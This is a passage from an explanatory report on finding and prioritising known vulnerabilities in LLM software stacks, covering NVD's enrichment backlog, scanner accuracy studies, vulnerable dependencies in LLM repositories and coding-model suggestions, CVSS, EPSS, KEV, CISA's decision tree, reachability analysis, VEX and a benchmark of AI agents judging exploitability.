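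Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* lists the three groups of CVEs that NIST now prioritises: those in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, those in software that the US federal government uses, and those in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it. Critical software includes operating systems, container environments, web browsers and tools that control access or monitor networks. It can also include a library that one of these products needs in order to run.

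No category on that list is specific to LLM software. A flaw in litellm or vLLM might qualify because a government agency uses the program or because attackers have started exploiting it, but much of the purpose of scanning is to find flaws before attackers exploit them.

NIST gives the remaining CVEs the status "Not Scheduled". They stay in NVD with their descriptions and links, but NIST has no current plan to add anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that NIST also stopped routinely enriching its backlog from before 1 March 2026. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular CVE. Programs that read the database will still receive the old label, "Deferred", according to NVD's *Vulnerability Status*.

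A scanner that matches through NVD's CPE names cannot connect an unenriched CVE to a product, so it may report nothing even though the CVE is in its database. OWASP's Dependency-Check is the most exposed because it depends heavily on this kind of matching. CVE-Bin-Tool uses NVD along with other sources. Grype mainly uses GitHub's advisories for Python packages but uses NVD for some software that has no package record, so most of the vulnerabilities it misses for this reason should be in that software.

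Other tools depend less on NIST when they check Python packages. GitHub's Dependabot reads GitHub's own advisories, OSV-Scanner reads OSV, and pip-audit can query either PyPI's vulnerability data or OSV. Trivy relies mainly on GitHub's advisories for these packages. These tools can still match litellm by package name and version range without NIST's help. OSV uses CPE ranges from NVD for some records of software outside the package registries, so its coverage of that software could still suffer.

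NIST has also stopped routinely scoring CVEs that already have a score from the authority that submitted them. In May, NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* page showed only GitHub's severity score for the litellm flaw, even though the flaw was already in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. A blocking rule that uses NIST's score and treats a missing score as harmless would not have blocked it.

Both agencies are trying to improve the data. In August NIST asked for public comments on a modernised NVD that could handle AI-driven vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). CISA followed with a plan for better CVE records (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). Until more authorities fill in package names and version ranges themselves, automatic matching will keep missing records like the one for CVE-2026-30623.

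### Disputed records and the Ray flaw

Some CVEs have complete records, but people disagree about whether the behaviour they describe is a flaw. The best-known example in AI software is CVE-2023-48022 in Ray, Anyscale's open-source system for spreading work across many machines. Teams use Ray to train models, and vLLM can use it to run one model on several servers.

Ray accepted jobs over the network without requiring a login, so anyone who could reach the right port could run code on the machines. Anyscale disputed that this was a vulnerability, because it told users in its documentation to run Ray only inside a strictly controlled network. The CVE entry therefore carried a note of the dispute, and Anyscale issued no patch at the time.

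In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers had been exploiting exposed Ray servers for seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Some scanners had not reported the CVE because it was disputed, so teams could run a scan, see no alert and leave the port open.

A disputed CVE entry remains published, unlike a rejected one. The CVE Program rejects an entry when, for example, it duplicates another, and NVD advises ignoring rejected entries. NVD has no separate status for disputes, so each scanner's developers decide whether to show, hide or label disputed entries.

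Showing disputed records is safer, because the dispute is often about who is responsible for preventing an attack that does work. Even a scanner that shows them could have missed vulnerable Ray installations if it matched by version range. The CVE description named only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, but the behaviour was not specific to those releases. Teams running Ray had to change who could reach the server, and a scanner cannot tell from the version number whether they did.

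### How accurate the scanners are

Two scanners can agree and still produce mostly false alerts. Zhou and colleagues gave Trivy and Grype the same accurate SBOMs and found almost complete agreement, even though the tools use different databases. When the researchers checked four repositories by hand, they confirmed only nine of the 113 vulnerabilities the tools had reported between them, so 92.0% of the alerts were false.

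The main cause of the false alarms was vulnerable code that the project could not reach. Such an alert can still have the right package and version, so the 92.0% figure does not mean that the tools misread that share of the version ranges. Four repositories are too few to give a reliable rate for other projects, and false-alarm rates exclude vulnerabilities that both scanners missed.

Agreement depends on whether the scanners can interpret the same inventory. *SBOMproof* (2025) found that when one tool wrote the SBOM for a container image and another scanned it, every combination detected fewer vulnerabilities than when the same or a matching tool did both jobs, and in many cases detected none. Zhou and colleagues used SBOMs made from lockfiles, which may explain why their results were so much more consistent.

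Raw finding counts are a poor way to choose a scanner. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) ran three vulnerability scanners on the same large set of container images. Grype produced 59.1 million findings, Trivy 45.0 million and OSV-Scanner 38.0 million. But Trivy successfully scanned only 79.9% of the images, compared with 96.4% for Grype. If the failed images were typical, adjusting for them would cut Grype's lead over Trivy from 31% to about 9%.

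Most of Trivy's errors came from several copies of the program competing for the same local cache, so a team that scans one image at a time may never see them. A team that runs many scans in parallel should make sure a failed scan is not mistaken for a clean one.

Measuring missed vulnerabilities requires a list of correct answers. Mandl and colleagues built one from OSV for widely used packages in Python, JavaScript, Java and .NET. They took recent stable releases of each package and queried OSV for the vulnerabilities affecting each version. They then compared several detection tools and services with this list and found systematic differences between them.

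The method makes the comparison repeatable, and the researchers published a program that rebuilds the dataset as OSV changes. However, the method favours tools that use OSV. If OSV lacks a record, a tool that misses the vulnerability is not penalised, and one that finds it in another source may appear wrong. Such a gap can arise with CVE-2026-30623, because its CVE entry has no package or version range to convert.

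The choice of database can matter just as much in small tests. Rasheed and colleagues switched off CVE-Bin-Tool's OSV data when they tested it with a renamed Java package. The tool's poor result therefore applies only to its other sources, including NVD, and a normal installation might do better.

Rosso and colleagues looked for a different error, in which a scanner accepts a valid SBOM but fails to look up a component and gives no warning. They wrote 16 small SBOMs with known correct results and ran seven scanners on each. Several scanners made this error. The tests concentrated on realistic edge cases, so they do not give an error rate for ordinary projects. Some developers updated their tools after the researchers reported the problems.

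A team can test its own scanner the same way. It could keep a small test SBOM containing litellm 1.82.6 and check after every update that the scanner still reports CVE-2026-42208. Adding litellm 1.83.10 would test the version comparison, because the scanner should report the management-page flaw for that release but not the SQL injection.

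## How common known vulnerabilities are in LLM projects

Several research teams have measured how often LLM projects contain known vulnerabilities. They use the same databases as scanners, so gaps and errors in those databases carry over into their results. Their percentages also have different denominators, sometimes within a single study.

### Vulnerable versions in open repositories

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the GitHub repositories of 52 open-source language models. These repositories hold the models' published code rather than finished products like the shop's chatbot. The researchers read the import statements to see which Python packages each repository used, then collected 890 vulnerabilities in those packages from Snyk's database.

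Four of their results are easy to mistake for percentages or averages of the same thing:

| Result | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 75.8% included a vulnerable version | 25 of the 33 repositories with a dependency file |
| 17.3% had merged a vulnerability-related change | 9 of all 52 repositories |
| Half the flaws took over 56.2 months to become public | 890 flaws in the packages, whether or not a repository used an affected version |
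| Half the updates came within 11 days | 79 version updates that maintainers merged |

The 25 repositories are 48% of the full sample. Nobody could check the 19 without a dependency file, so the share for all 52 could be anywhere from 48% to 85%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the number with a dependency file as 30, without explaining the difference.)

The 75.8% also depends on the researchers' choice to count a version range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version. A line such as `transformers>=4.28` would count even if a fresh installation fetched a newer release with no known flaws. This test classed 28.5% of the ranges as vulnerable, compared with 19.8% of the exact pins. The pins are better evidence because the installer has to fetch the pinned version. The repository for StarCoder, a code-writing model, pinned tqdm 4.65.0 and transformers 4.28.1, which both have known flaws.

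Counting only the versions an installer would choose would probably lower the 75.8% figure, while counting transitive dependencies, which the dependency files mostly leave out, would probably raise it.

### How long flaws stay hidden and unfixed

The 56.2 months run from a package's first affected release to the publication of the flaw. Perhaps nobody knew about the bug for most of that time. The figure therefore measures how old flaws are when they become public, not how long maintainers take to repair them.

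Liu and colleagues compare this median with the 39 months found in an earlier study of 698 Python packages, and suggest that packages used in LLM projects get less scrutiny. The comparison is weak evidence for that. Three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, account for 71% of the 890 flaws, and Django and Ansible are general-purpose tools that long predate language models. TensorFlow alone had 200 of the 239 flaws published in 2021, so the history of one machine-learning library has a large effect on the median. Advisories that give only an upper version limit also make the comparison less reliable, because they make a flaw appear as old as the package.

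Package maintainers fixed 68.9% of the flaws before public disclosure and 28% afterwards. The later fixes had a median delay of 25 days. The other 3.1% of flaws had no fix.

It is less clear how quickly LLM projects install those fixes. The researchers found 914 merged changes that mentioned security in the 52 repositories, and judged that 100 of them concerned real vulnerabilities. All 100 came from nine repositories, mostly the popular ones, and 79 of the changes updated a package version. Half of those 79 updates were made within 11 days of the clean release, and the slowest took 502 days. These figures leave out repositories that never updated, since they have no delay to measure. The search would also miss a routine upgrade that fixed a flaw without mentioning security, so more than nine repositories may have installed fixes.

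*Security in the Wild* (Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, AIware 2025 conference) examines 50 GitHub advisories, published up to June 2025, for flaws in LLM projects' own code. Of these, 21 were for applications such as Open WebUI and 29 were for three frameworks that run models, mainly vLLM and llama.cpp. Fixes for applications took 234 days on average, but the median was 41 days, so a few very slow cases pull up the average. Fixes for frameworks took 504 days on average, with a median of 398.5 days.

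These times are also longer than the repairs themselves took, because the researchers measured from the release of a vulnerable version to the release of the fixed one, including the period before anyone noticed the bug. For 19 of the 46 patched flaws, the advisory gave no starting version, so they counted from the project's first release.

They contrast their averages with about 40 days for ordinary open-source projects on GitHub, but also cite about two years for Chromium and seven for OpenSSL. Differences in method and project age probably explain this range as much as differences between maintainers do. For example, vLLM was first released in June 2023, so none of its flaws could have been seven years old.

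*SoK* (2026), a review of what language models can do in vulnerability research, examined a decade of public records for software in general and found no noticeable change in the time between a vulnerability being reported and being fixed.

### Where in the stack the flaws are

For a count by layer, the largest study is by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (the title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a label for survey papers in security). They started from 567 popular LLM repositories on GitHub and gathered flaws reported between January 2023 and October 2024. The 529 they kept came from 75 projects:

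| Part of the stack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Front ends and applications | 210 | 39.7% |
| Logging and operations tools | 124 | 23.4% |
| Training frameworks | 67 | 12.7% |
| Orchestration frameworks | 33 | 6.2% |
| Model serving and inference | 28 | 5.3% |
| Gateways | 10 | 1.9% |
| Everything else | 57 | 10.8% |

The table shows where people reported flaws, which partly depends on where they looked. About two thirds of the candidate reports came from huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. Four projects accounted for 178 of the 529 flaws. The low count for gateways doesn't mean they are safe, since one gateway, litellm, had at least four advisories in 2026.

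Serving software also looks different in the smaller study by Gomez-Rangel and colleagues, where vLLM accounts for 18 of the 50 advisories. Their 21 application advisories came from 10 of the 89 applications they selected. The other 79 may have had no serious flaws, or their maintainers may never have published an advisory.

Most of the flaws are familiar types. The applications mainly had web bugs, such as letting users make the server send requests to addresses they choose. The frameworks had crashes, memory errors and unsafe loading of data. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) studied 295 GitHub advisories for LLM-related packages and found no coding weakness specific to LLMs. The most common types were code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialization, which is the problem with pickle. Ordinary advisories can describe such flaws well enough for a scanner to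 match them.

Only two of the 50 flaws in *Security in the Wild* came from a third-party dependency, but studies of a project's own advisories can't show how many of its dependencies are vulnerable. When a package has a flaw, its maintainers normally publish the advisory, and the applications that install the package do not.

Early counts also exist for MCP servers, small programs that connect a model to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites a study that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers. The study analysed the servers' code, so its rate can include bugs with no public record. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 servers. This sample includes only servers with reported flaws, so it does not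 give a rate for MCP servers in general.

### Versions that coding models choose

A vulnerable version can also enter a project because a language model suggested it. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python programming questions from Stack Overflow. In one test, they asked each model to write a version number beside every library it imported. They then looked up the versions in OSV's data as of February 2026.

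They repeated the test with an added instruction to avoid versions with known CVEs, and again with a list of suitable versions in the prompt. The last three columns give the percentage of tasks with at least one vulnerable version:

| Model | Library uses with a stated version | No help | Instruction | Versions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
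| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.3% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.9% | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94.2% | 50.4% | 49.4% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.3% | 51.7% | 50.8% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.8% | 36.7% | 36.8% | 23.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 52.1% | 50.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 57.9% | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% |

The instruction made almost no difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with it. Supplying versions helped every model. Some risk remained because 8.67% of the libraries had no release free of known CVEs and the models added libraries not on the list.

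The models tended to repeat popular older versions. When they gave a version for requests, a library for fetching web pages, it was 2.31.0 about 75% of the time. Depending on the model, the median chosen version came out 9 to 31 months before the training data ended, and 72% to 91% of the CVEs in the chosen versions were already public by then. The training data probably included warnings about many of these flaws, but the models still chose the affected versions.

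The rates are high partly because Wang, Wu and colleagues included only libraries with at least one recorded CVE, so the results do not apply to Python packages in general. They also counted each missing version as the newest release, which probably explains why Django 6.0.1, a very recent release at the time, topped the list of vulnerable choices.

The versions that the researchers filled in matter most in a separate test, where the models wrote a requirements file. GPT-5.4 stated a version for only about 176 of its 2,728 library uses, yet the researchers counted more than 400 uses as vulnerable, so most of those must have had filled-in versions. The same caution applies to Qwen3-30B's results in the table, but much less to GPT-5.4's, because GPT-5.4 stated a version for nearly every library in the test that the table covers.

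The rate is much lower in real code changes. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 117,062 dependency changes in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. When coding agents (models that edit a project and run commands themselves) added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for humans. A patched version was available for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices.

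The agents' 2.46% rate is per package change, across all kinds of packages, and excludes flaws published after the change. The chat models' Stack Overflow rate of about 50% is per task, for libraries with a history of CVEs, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The gap between agents and humans is also hard to interpret, because the two groups may have had different tasks. Even so, the agents' changes introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, while the humans' introduced 659 and fixed 1,975.

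More recent agents tend to avoid out-of-date versions when they let a package manager pick the version. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 programming tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three times each. Claude declared an out-of-date version in 29% of valid runs and DeepSeek in 39%. Neither agent declared one in any Python run, because they mostly used a command that fetches the newest release. GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated builds, has no such command, so the agents wrote versions from memory and declared an out-of-date one in every run that involved it.

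The researchers then added a check that rejected any out-of-date version and gave the agent the current version number. Claude ended on the newest release in 39 of 42 out-of-date runs, and DeepSeek did in 52 of 54. However, a version's age doesn't determine whether it is safe. The check would have accepted the malicious litellm 1.82.8 while it was the newest release on PyPI.

### From a vulnerable version to a possible attack

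None of these rates measures the share of projects that someone could attack. An attack can work only if the vulnerable version is installed, the application uses the faulty code in a way that triggers the flaw, and the attacker can supply the input. Liu and colleagues checked only whether the dependency file allowed a vulnerable version, and they acknowledge that a project may never call the faulty function.

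One of their own examples is CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw in PyTorch up to version 2.5.1. A malicious model file can use it to run code through a loading method that people had thought safe. If the chatbot's server had one of those PyTorch versions and loaded the stranger's pickle file that way, the shop would be in real danger. Another application might have the same version installed only because some package required it, and never load a model file. A survey of versions would count both as vulnerable.

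Whether a known vulnerability is exploitable can also depend on how a team deploys the software. vLLM's maintainers decided not to patch CVE-2025-30165, the pickle flaw from the ShadowMQ group. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues report that the maintainers decided this because an attack required either an uncommon deployment or an old version that vLLM no longer used by default. An installation can therefore match the CVE record without meeting either condition. Teams can test some of this with reachability analysis, but researchers surveying hundreds of repositories rarely have the information to do so.

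A project can still be open to attack when a scan finds no known vulnerabilities, because some fixes don't work. Wang, Zhao and colleagues examined the 300 flaws in their sample that had fixes and found that 24 of the fixes were ineffective, which led to 34 further vulnerabilities. In MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, attackers could delete files outside the permitted folder by disguising the dots in a file path. The maintainers patched this flaw, recorded as CVE-2023-6831, but a different disguise got past the patch and was recorded as CVE-2024-1560. Until the second record appeared, a scan of a patched server would have reported nothing, even though attackers could still delete its files.

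### What the samples leave out

These studies of LLM projects all use public code, mostly from popular GitHub repositories. Companies usually keep their lockfiles, container images and network settings private, so the researchers could not see which software versions commercial applications run or who can reach the applications. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to commercial software.

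Vulnerable versions could be more or less common in commercial applications than in research repositories. A company with a security team may upgrade faster than the volunteers who maintain a research repository, and may keep a vulnerable service off the public internet. But it may also stay on an old version for years because an upgrade would break something customers use. Commercial applications often hold customer data and payment credentials, so an attack on one could do more damage even if vulnerable versions were less common.

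Sharma and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by the monitoring company Datadog, which found that the median dependency in production services was 278 days behind its latest major version. Production data is closer to commercial practice than a survey of model repositories, but this figure measures the age of dependencies rather than their known vulnerabilities.

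## Deciding which findings matter

A scan of the chatbot's packages and container image can return hundreds of matches, far more than a team can fix in a day. Several sources of information can help the team choose which to fix first. CVSS measures how severe an attack would be. EPSS and the KEV catalogue help show whether attackers use a flaw anywhere in the world, while reachability analysis and VEX statements help show whether it affects a particular application.

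### How many known vulnerabilities attackers use

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI, and says attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws.

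VulnCheck calculates that percentage by dividing the number of vulnerabilities newly confirmed as exploited in a period by the number of CVEs published in the same period (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). It confirmed 495 in the first half of 2026, which implies that about 35,000 CVEs were published. Some of the 495 had been public for years. The figure is lower when only one year's CVEs are followed. VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had exploited 1% of the 2025 CVEs by the end of that year. This share will grow, because evidence of exploitation often appears months later.

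The ratio can also fall while attacks increase. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year and additions to CISA's catalogue rose 37%. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, never uses this ratio, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, which raises the number of CVEs without affecting the number that attackers exploit.

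Suppose the shop's scanner reports 1,000 findings, each a different CVE. If attackers exploit 1.4% of CVEs, they would be using about 14 of these somewhere, or about ten if the rate is 1%. A team with time to fix 100, chosen at random, could expect to fix one or two of the 14.

The shop's findings are not a random sample of all CVEs, so its real number could be quite different. A third of the exploited flaws in Garrity's count were in content management systems, largely WordPress plugins, and the chatbot has none of those. But attackers are starting to target AI gateways and agent tools, and the chatbot's litellm version has at least two flaws in CISA's catalogue. One is the SQL injection, CVE-2026-42208. The other is the command injection CVE-2026-42271, which Vulners' *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE* covers. The number of findings can also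 overstate the number of CVEs, because one flaw in a base image can appear again in every container built from it. 1,000 findings may represent only a few hundred CVEs.

### Severity scores

To produce a CVSS score, an analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs an account, and a formula turns the answers into a number. For a flaw whose damage stays within the vulnerable component, version 3.1 uses this formula:

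```
impact         = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))
exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
base score     = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place
                 (maximum 10; zero if there is no impact)
```

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0.56 when high. AV is how the attacker connects, AC is how complex the attack is, PR is what privileges it needs, and UI is whether a user must do something. For the SQL injection, all three losses are high, which gives an impact of 5.87. The attack works over a network (0.85), is simple (0.77), and needs no account (0.85) and no help from a user (0.85), which gives an exploitability of 3.89. The sum rounds up to 9.8.

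CVE-2026-30623, which lets some users run commands on the litellm server, also has a score of 9.8. CISA's analysts recorded in the CVE Program's entry that the attacker needs no privileges, but LiteLLM reports that the attacker needs a valid API key. Changing the privileges required from "none" to "low" reduces the score to 8.8, below the usual threshold of 9.0 for "critical".

Scores from different CVSS versions can reverse a ranking. These are the published scores for the four litellm flaws, with GHSA-4xpc-pv4p-pm3w under its CVE number:

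| Flaw | CVSS 4.0 | CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 (SQL injection) | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-35030 (login tokens) | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| CVE-2026-30623 (running commands) | none | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-49468 (management pages) | 9.5 | 8.1 |

The SQL injection has the lowest CVSS 4.0 score of the four, although it is the only one in the KEV catalogue. CVSS 4.0 rates harm to other systems separately. GitHub rated that harm "high" for CVE-2026-35030 and CVE-2026-49468 but "none" for the SQL injection, as the CVE Program's entry shows. The "none" rating is hard to defend, because the stolen database holds credentials for other services.

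A CVSS base score leaves out how likely an attack is and how a particular team has configured the software. CVSS has optional metrics for both, but scanners usually show only the base score. Severity also does little to narrow the search. Microsoft's October 2026 release, for example, covered 1,415 flaws, of which Microsoft rated 85 critical and attackers had exploited one, according to Hinton.

### Forecasts and records of exploitation

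EPSS estimates the probability that someone, anywhere, will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. The estimate comes from a statistical model trained on past exploitation attempts and on features of each CVE, such as whether exploit code is public. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams that also maintains CVSS, publishes the scores and updates them daily.

On 8 June 2026 the SQL injection had an EPSS score of 0.569, an estimated 57% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, according to thrunt's *BerriAI LiteLLM SQL Injection Vulnerability*. The same page gives the score a percentile of 98.2, meaning it was higher than the scores of about 98% of CVEs. The percentile is easy to misread as a 98% chance of exploitation. By then, the flaw had been in the KEV catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities for a month. A team that already has evidence of attacks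 should rely on that evidence instead of the forecast.

Many low-scoring findings can also pose a high combined risk. Suppose a team dismisses 100 findings because each has an EPSS score of only 1%. If the attacks were independent, the chance that attackers would exploit at least one of these vulnerabilities within 30 days would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue when it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. A listing is strong evidence that attackers can use the flaw, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the flaw is safe. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions in the year to 27 November, fewer than the 495 exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in six months. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of those 495 against its own decoy servers, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. The unlisted flaws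 included two in LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows. VulnCheck sells exploitation data, so it has an interest in finding more than CISA does, but attacks on its own servers are direct evidence of exploitation.

Exploited flaws can also be listed late. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) reported the exploitation on 29 April, nine days before CISA listed the flaw. For the flaws VulnCheck first recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026, the median time from the CVE's publication to VulnCheck's listing was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had begun exploiting 23% of these flaws on or before the day their CVEs were published.

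### CISA's decision tree

CISA now combines some of this information in a decision tree. The method is called SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), and its result is an action instead of a score. In June 2026 CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) ordered US civilian agencies to set patching deadlines by four questions:

- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network?
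- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Does a successful attack give partial or total control?

CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists the deadline for each of the 16 combinations, which fit in a small grid:

| Attack and impact | Not in KEV, private | Not in KEV, public | In KEV, private | In KEV, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, partial control | Next system upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
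| Manual, total control | Next system upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
| Automatable, partial control | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Automatable, total control | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days and investigation | 3 days and investigation |

The investigation is a check for signs that someone has already broken in. Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for suppliers to adopt matching rules. A private shop doesn't have to follow these rules, but CISA (2026) recommends the approach to any organisation.

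The tree needs data that may not exist. According to the directive, CISA publishes its answers on exploitation, automation and impact for every CVE. *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* (Garrity) put the actual coverage at 45.8% on the day the directive came out. For the other CVEs, a team has to judge automation and impact itself or buy the answers from a company such as VulnCheck.

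The tree also does not include a question about configuration. CISA classed all four litellm flaws as automatable with total impact, including one that can be exploited only when an administrator has turned on an optional login method. The three flaws outside the KEV catalogue therefore get the same deadline, 60 days on a private network or three days on a public one. To prioritize among them, the team has to check how its own application uses the software.

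### Reachability analysis

Many findings concern code that the application never runs. Reachability analysis tries to identify them, usually with a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Suppose the chatbot let customers upload photos and used Pillow, a Python image library, to shrink them. Versions of Pillow before 10.2.0 have a flaw in a function called `ImageMath.eval`. A reachability tool would work through these steps:

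1. Identify the vulnerable function from the advisory or the patch.
2. Read the source code of the application and its dependencies, and list every function.
3. Draw an arrow from each function to each function it can call. The chatbot's `handle_upload` calls `make_thumbnail`, which calls Pillow's `Image.open` and `Image.thumbnail`.
4. Start from the functions that outside input can trigger, here `handle_upload`, and follow the arrows.
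5. If no path arrives at `ImageMath.eval`, mark the finding as unreachable.

Python makes step 3 difficult because a program can choose a function while it is running:

```python
def edit_photo(image, tool_name):
    tool = getattr(photo_tools, tool_name)
    return tool(image)
```

Here `tool_name` might come from a customer's request, so the source code does not show which function will run. The analysis can either add arrows to every function in `photo_tools` and raise false alarms, or add none and miss a real path.

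Plug-ins cause a similar problem. At startup, vLLM can load installed plug-ins that the application's code never mentions. Much of vLLM's work also happens in compiled C++ and GPU code, which a graph built from Python source doesn't cover. A flaw in that compiled code may look unreachable even though every customer question passes through the code.

The shop's chatbot code sends requests to litellm over the network and never calls litellm's functions directly. A call graph that starts from the shop's code would therefore show no path to the SQL injection, even though the vulnerable query is in the running server. The analysis has to start from the litellm server's web routes.

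Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-BENCH*, measured what reachability analysis removes and what it misses. They used 30 cases in the programming language Go, because only Go had reliable records of which functions were vulnerable. Experts had judged seven of the 30 projects to be truly affected. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Method | Cases flagged | Affected cases found |
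|---|---|---|
| OSV-Scanner, version matching | 29 | 7 of 7 |
| OSV-Scanner with reachability | 21 | 6 of 7 |
| govulncheck | 9 | 2 of 7 |

Reachability analysis removed 28% of OSV-Scanner's alerts, including one that was real. The Go developers' tool, govulncheck, has to build a project before analysing it and could build only 19 of the 30 projects, so build failures may explain some of its misses. Most of the alerts left after reachability analysis were still false, though the sample is small. A path in a call graph may depend on conditions that can never all be true, and the tools generally do not check for this.

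### VEX statements

A supplier that has investigated a flaw can publish its conclusion as a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement. The statement names a product and a vulnerability and gives a status: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" status should come with a reason, for example that the vulnerable code is absent or never runs. Scanners can read the statement and hide the finding.

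The shop can write one for itself. In CycloneDX, the format of its component list, the main part of a statement about CVE-2026-35030 might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "CVE-2026-35030",
  "analysis": {
    "state": "not_affected",
    "justification": "requires_configuration",
    "detail": "enable_jwt_auth is off in the deployed gateway"
  }
}
```

The VEX format has no way to check that the statement is true. Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX only communicates the result of an analysis, which the software's producer has to do instead of its users. The shop's statement would also become false as soon as somebody turned the option on.

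A supplier's statement applies only to the product it names. Red Hat lists the container image for its Ansible chatbot as affected by the management-page flaw, and earlier builds as affected by CVE-2026-35030. It lists the image as unaffected by the SQL injection, probably because the image contains a litellm release older than 1.81.16, the version that introduced that flaw. The shop runs 1.82.6, so copying Red Hat's "unaffected" status would hide its most urgent finding.

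### How well AI agents judge exploitability

Writing these statements takes expert time. Shi and colleagues, from Purdue University and Red Hat, built VEX-Bench to test whether AI agents could write them. They searched 100 popular GitHub repositories for proposed changes that mentioned a CVE and altered a dependency file. Five annotators spent about half an hour on each case, and at least one other person reviewed each judgement. The benchmark has 75 cases from 35 projects in Go, Java and Python, with a median of about 273,000 lines of code.

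An agent received a project's source code and a CVE identifier. It had ten minutes to look up the flaw, inspect the code and decide whether the project was affected. If it decided the project was not affected, it had to pick a reason why. The experts had found that 22 of the 75 projects were affected. In 38 others, the vulnerable code was present but unreachable. The remaining 15 were safe because of their configuration or environment, or because they did not contain the vulnerable code.

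Shi and colleagues ran nine models three times each and averaged the results:

| Model | Correct on affected or not | Affected cases found | Flagged cases truly affected | Correct including the reason | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 72.7% | 88.7% | 78.2% | $1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4% | 87.9% | 76.3% | 76.4% | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.4% | 68.2% | 77.8% | 74.7% | $0.10 |
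| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 68.2% | 74.6% | 76.0% | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.2% | 53.0% | 79.1% | 66.7% | $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.8% | 68.4% | 67.1% | $0.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.8% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 72.9% | $0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.9% | 40.9% | 62.7% | 58.7% | $0.03 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 71.1% | 54.6% | 75.1% | 59.1% | $0.04 |

Only 22 of the 75 cases were affected projects, so a program that always answered "not affected" would be correct 70.7% of the time. The accuracy of the two weakest models therefore means little. The best agents did far better than ordinary scanners such as OSV-Scanner, which flagged 62 cases and still missed five of the affected projects.

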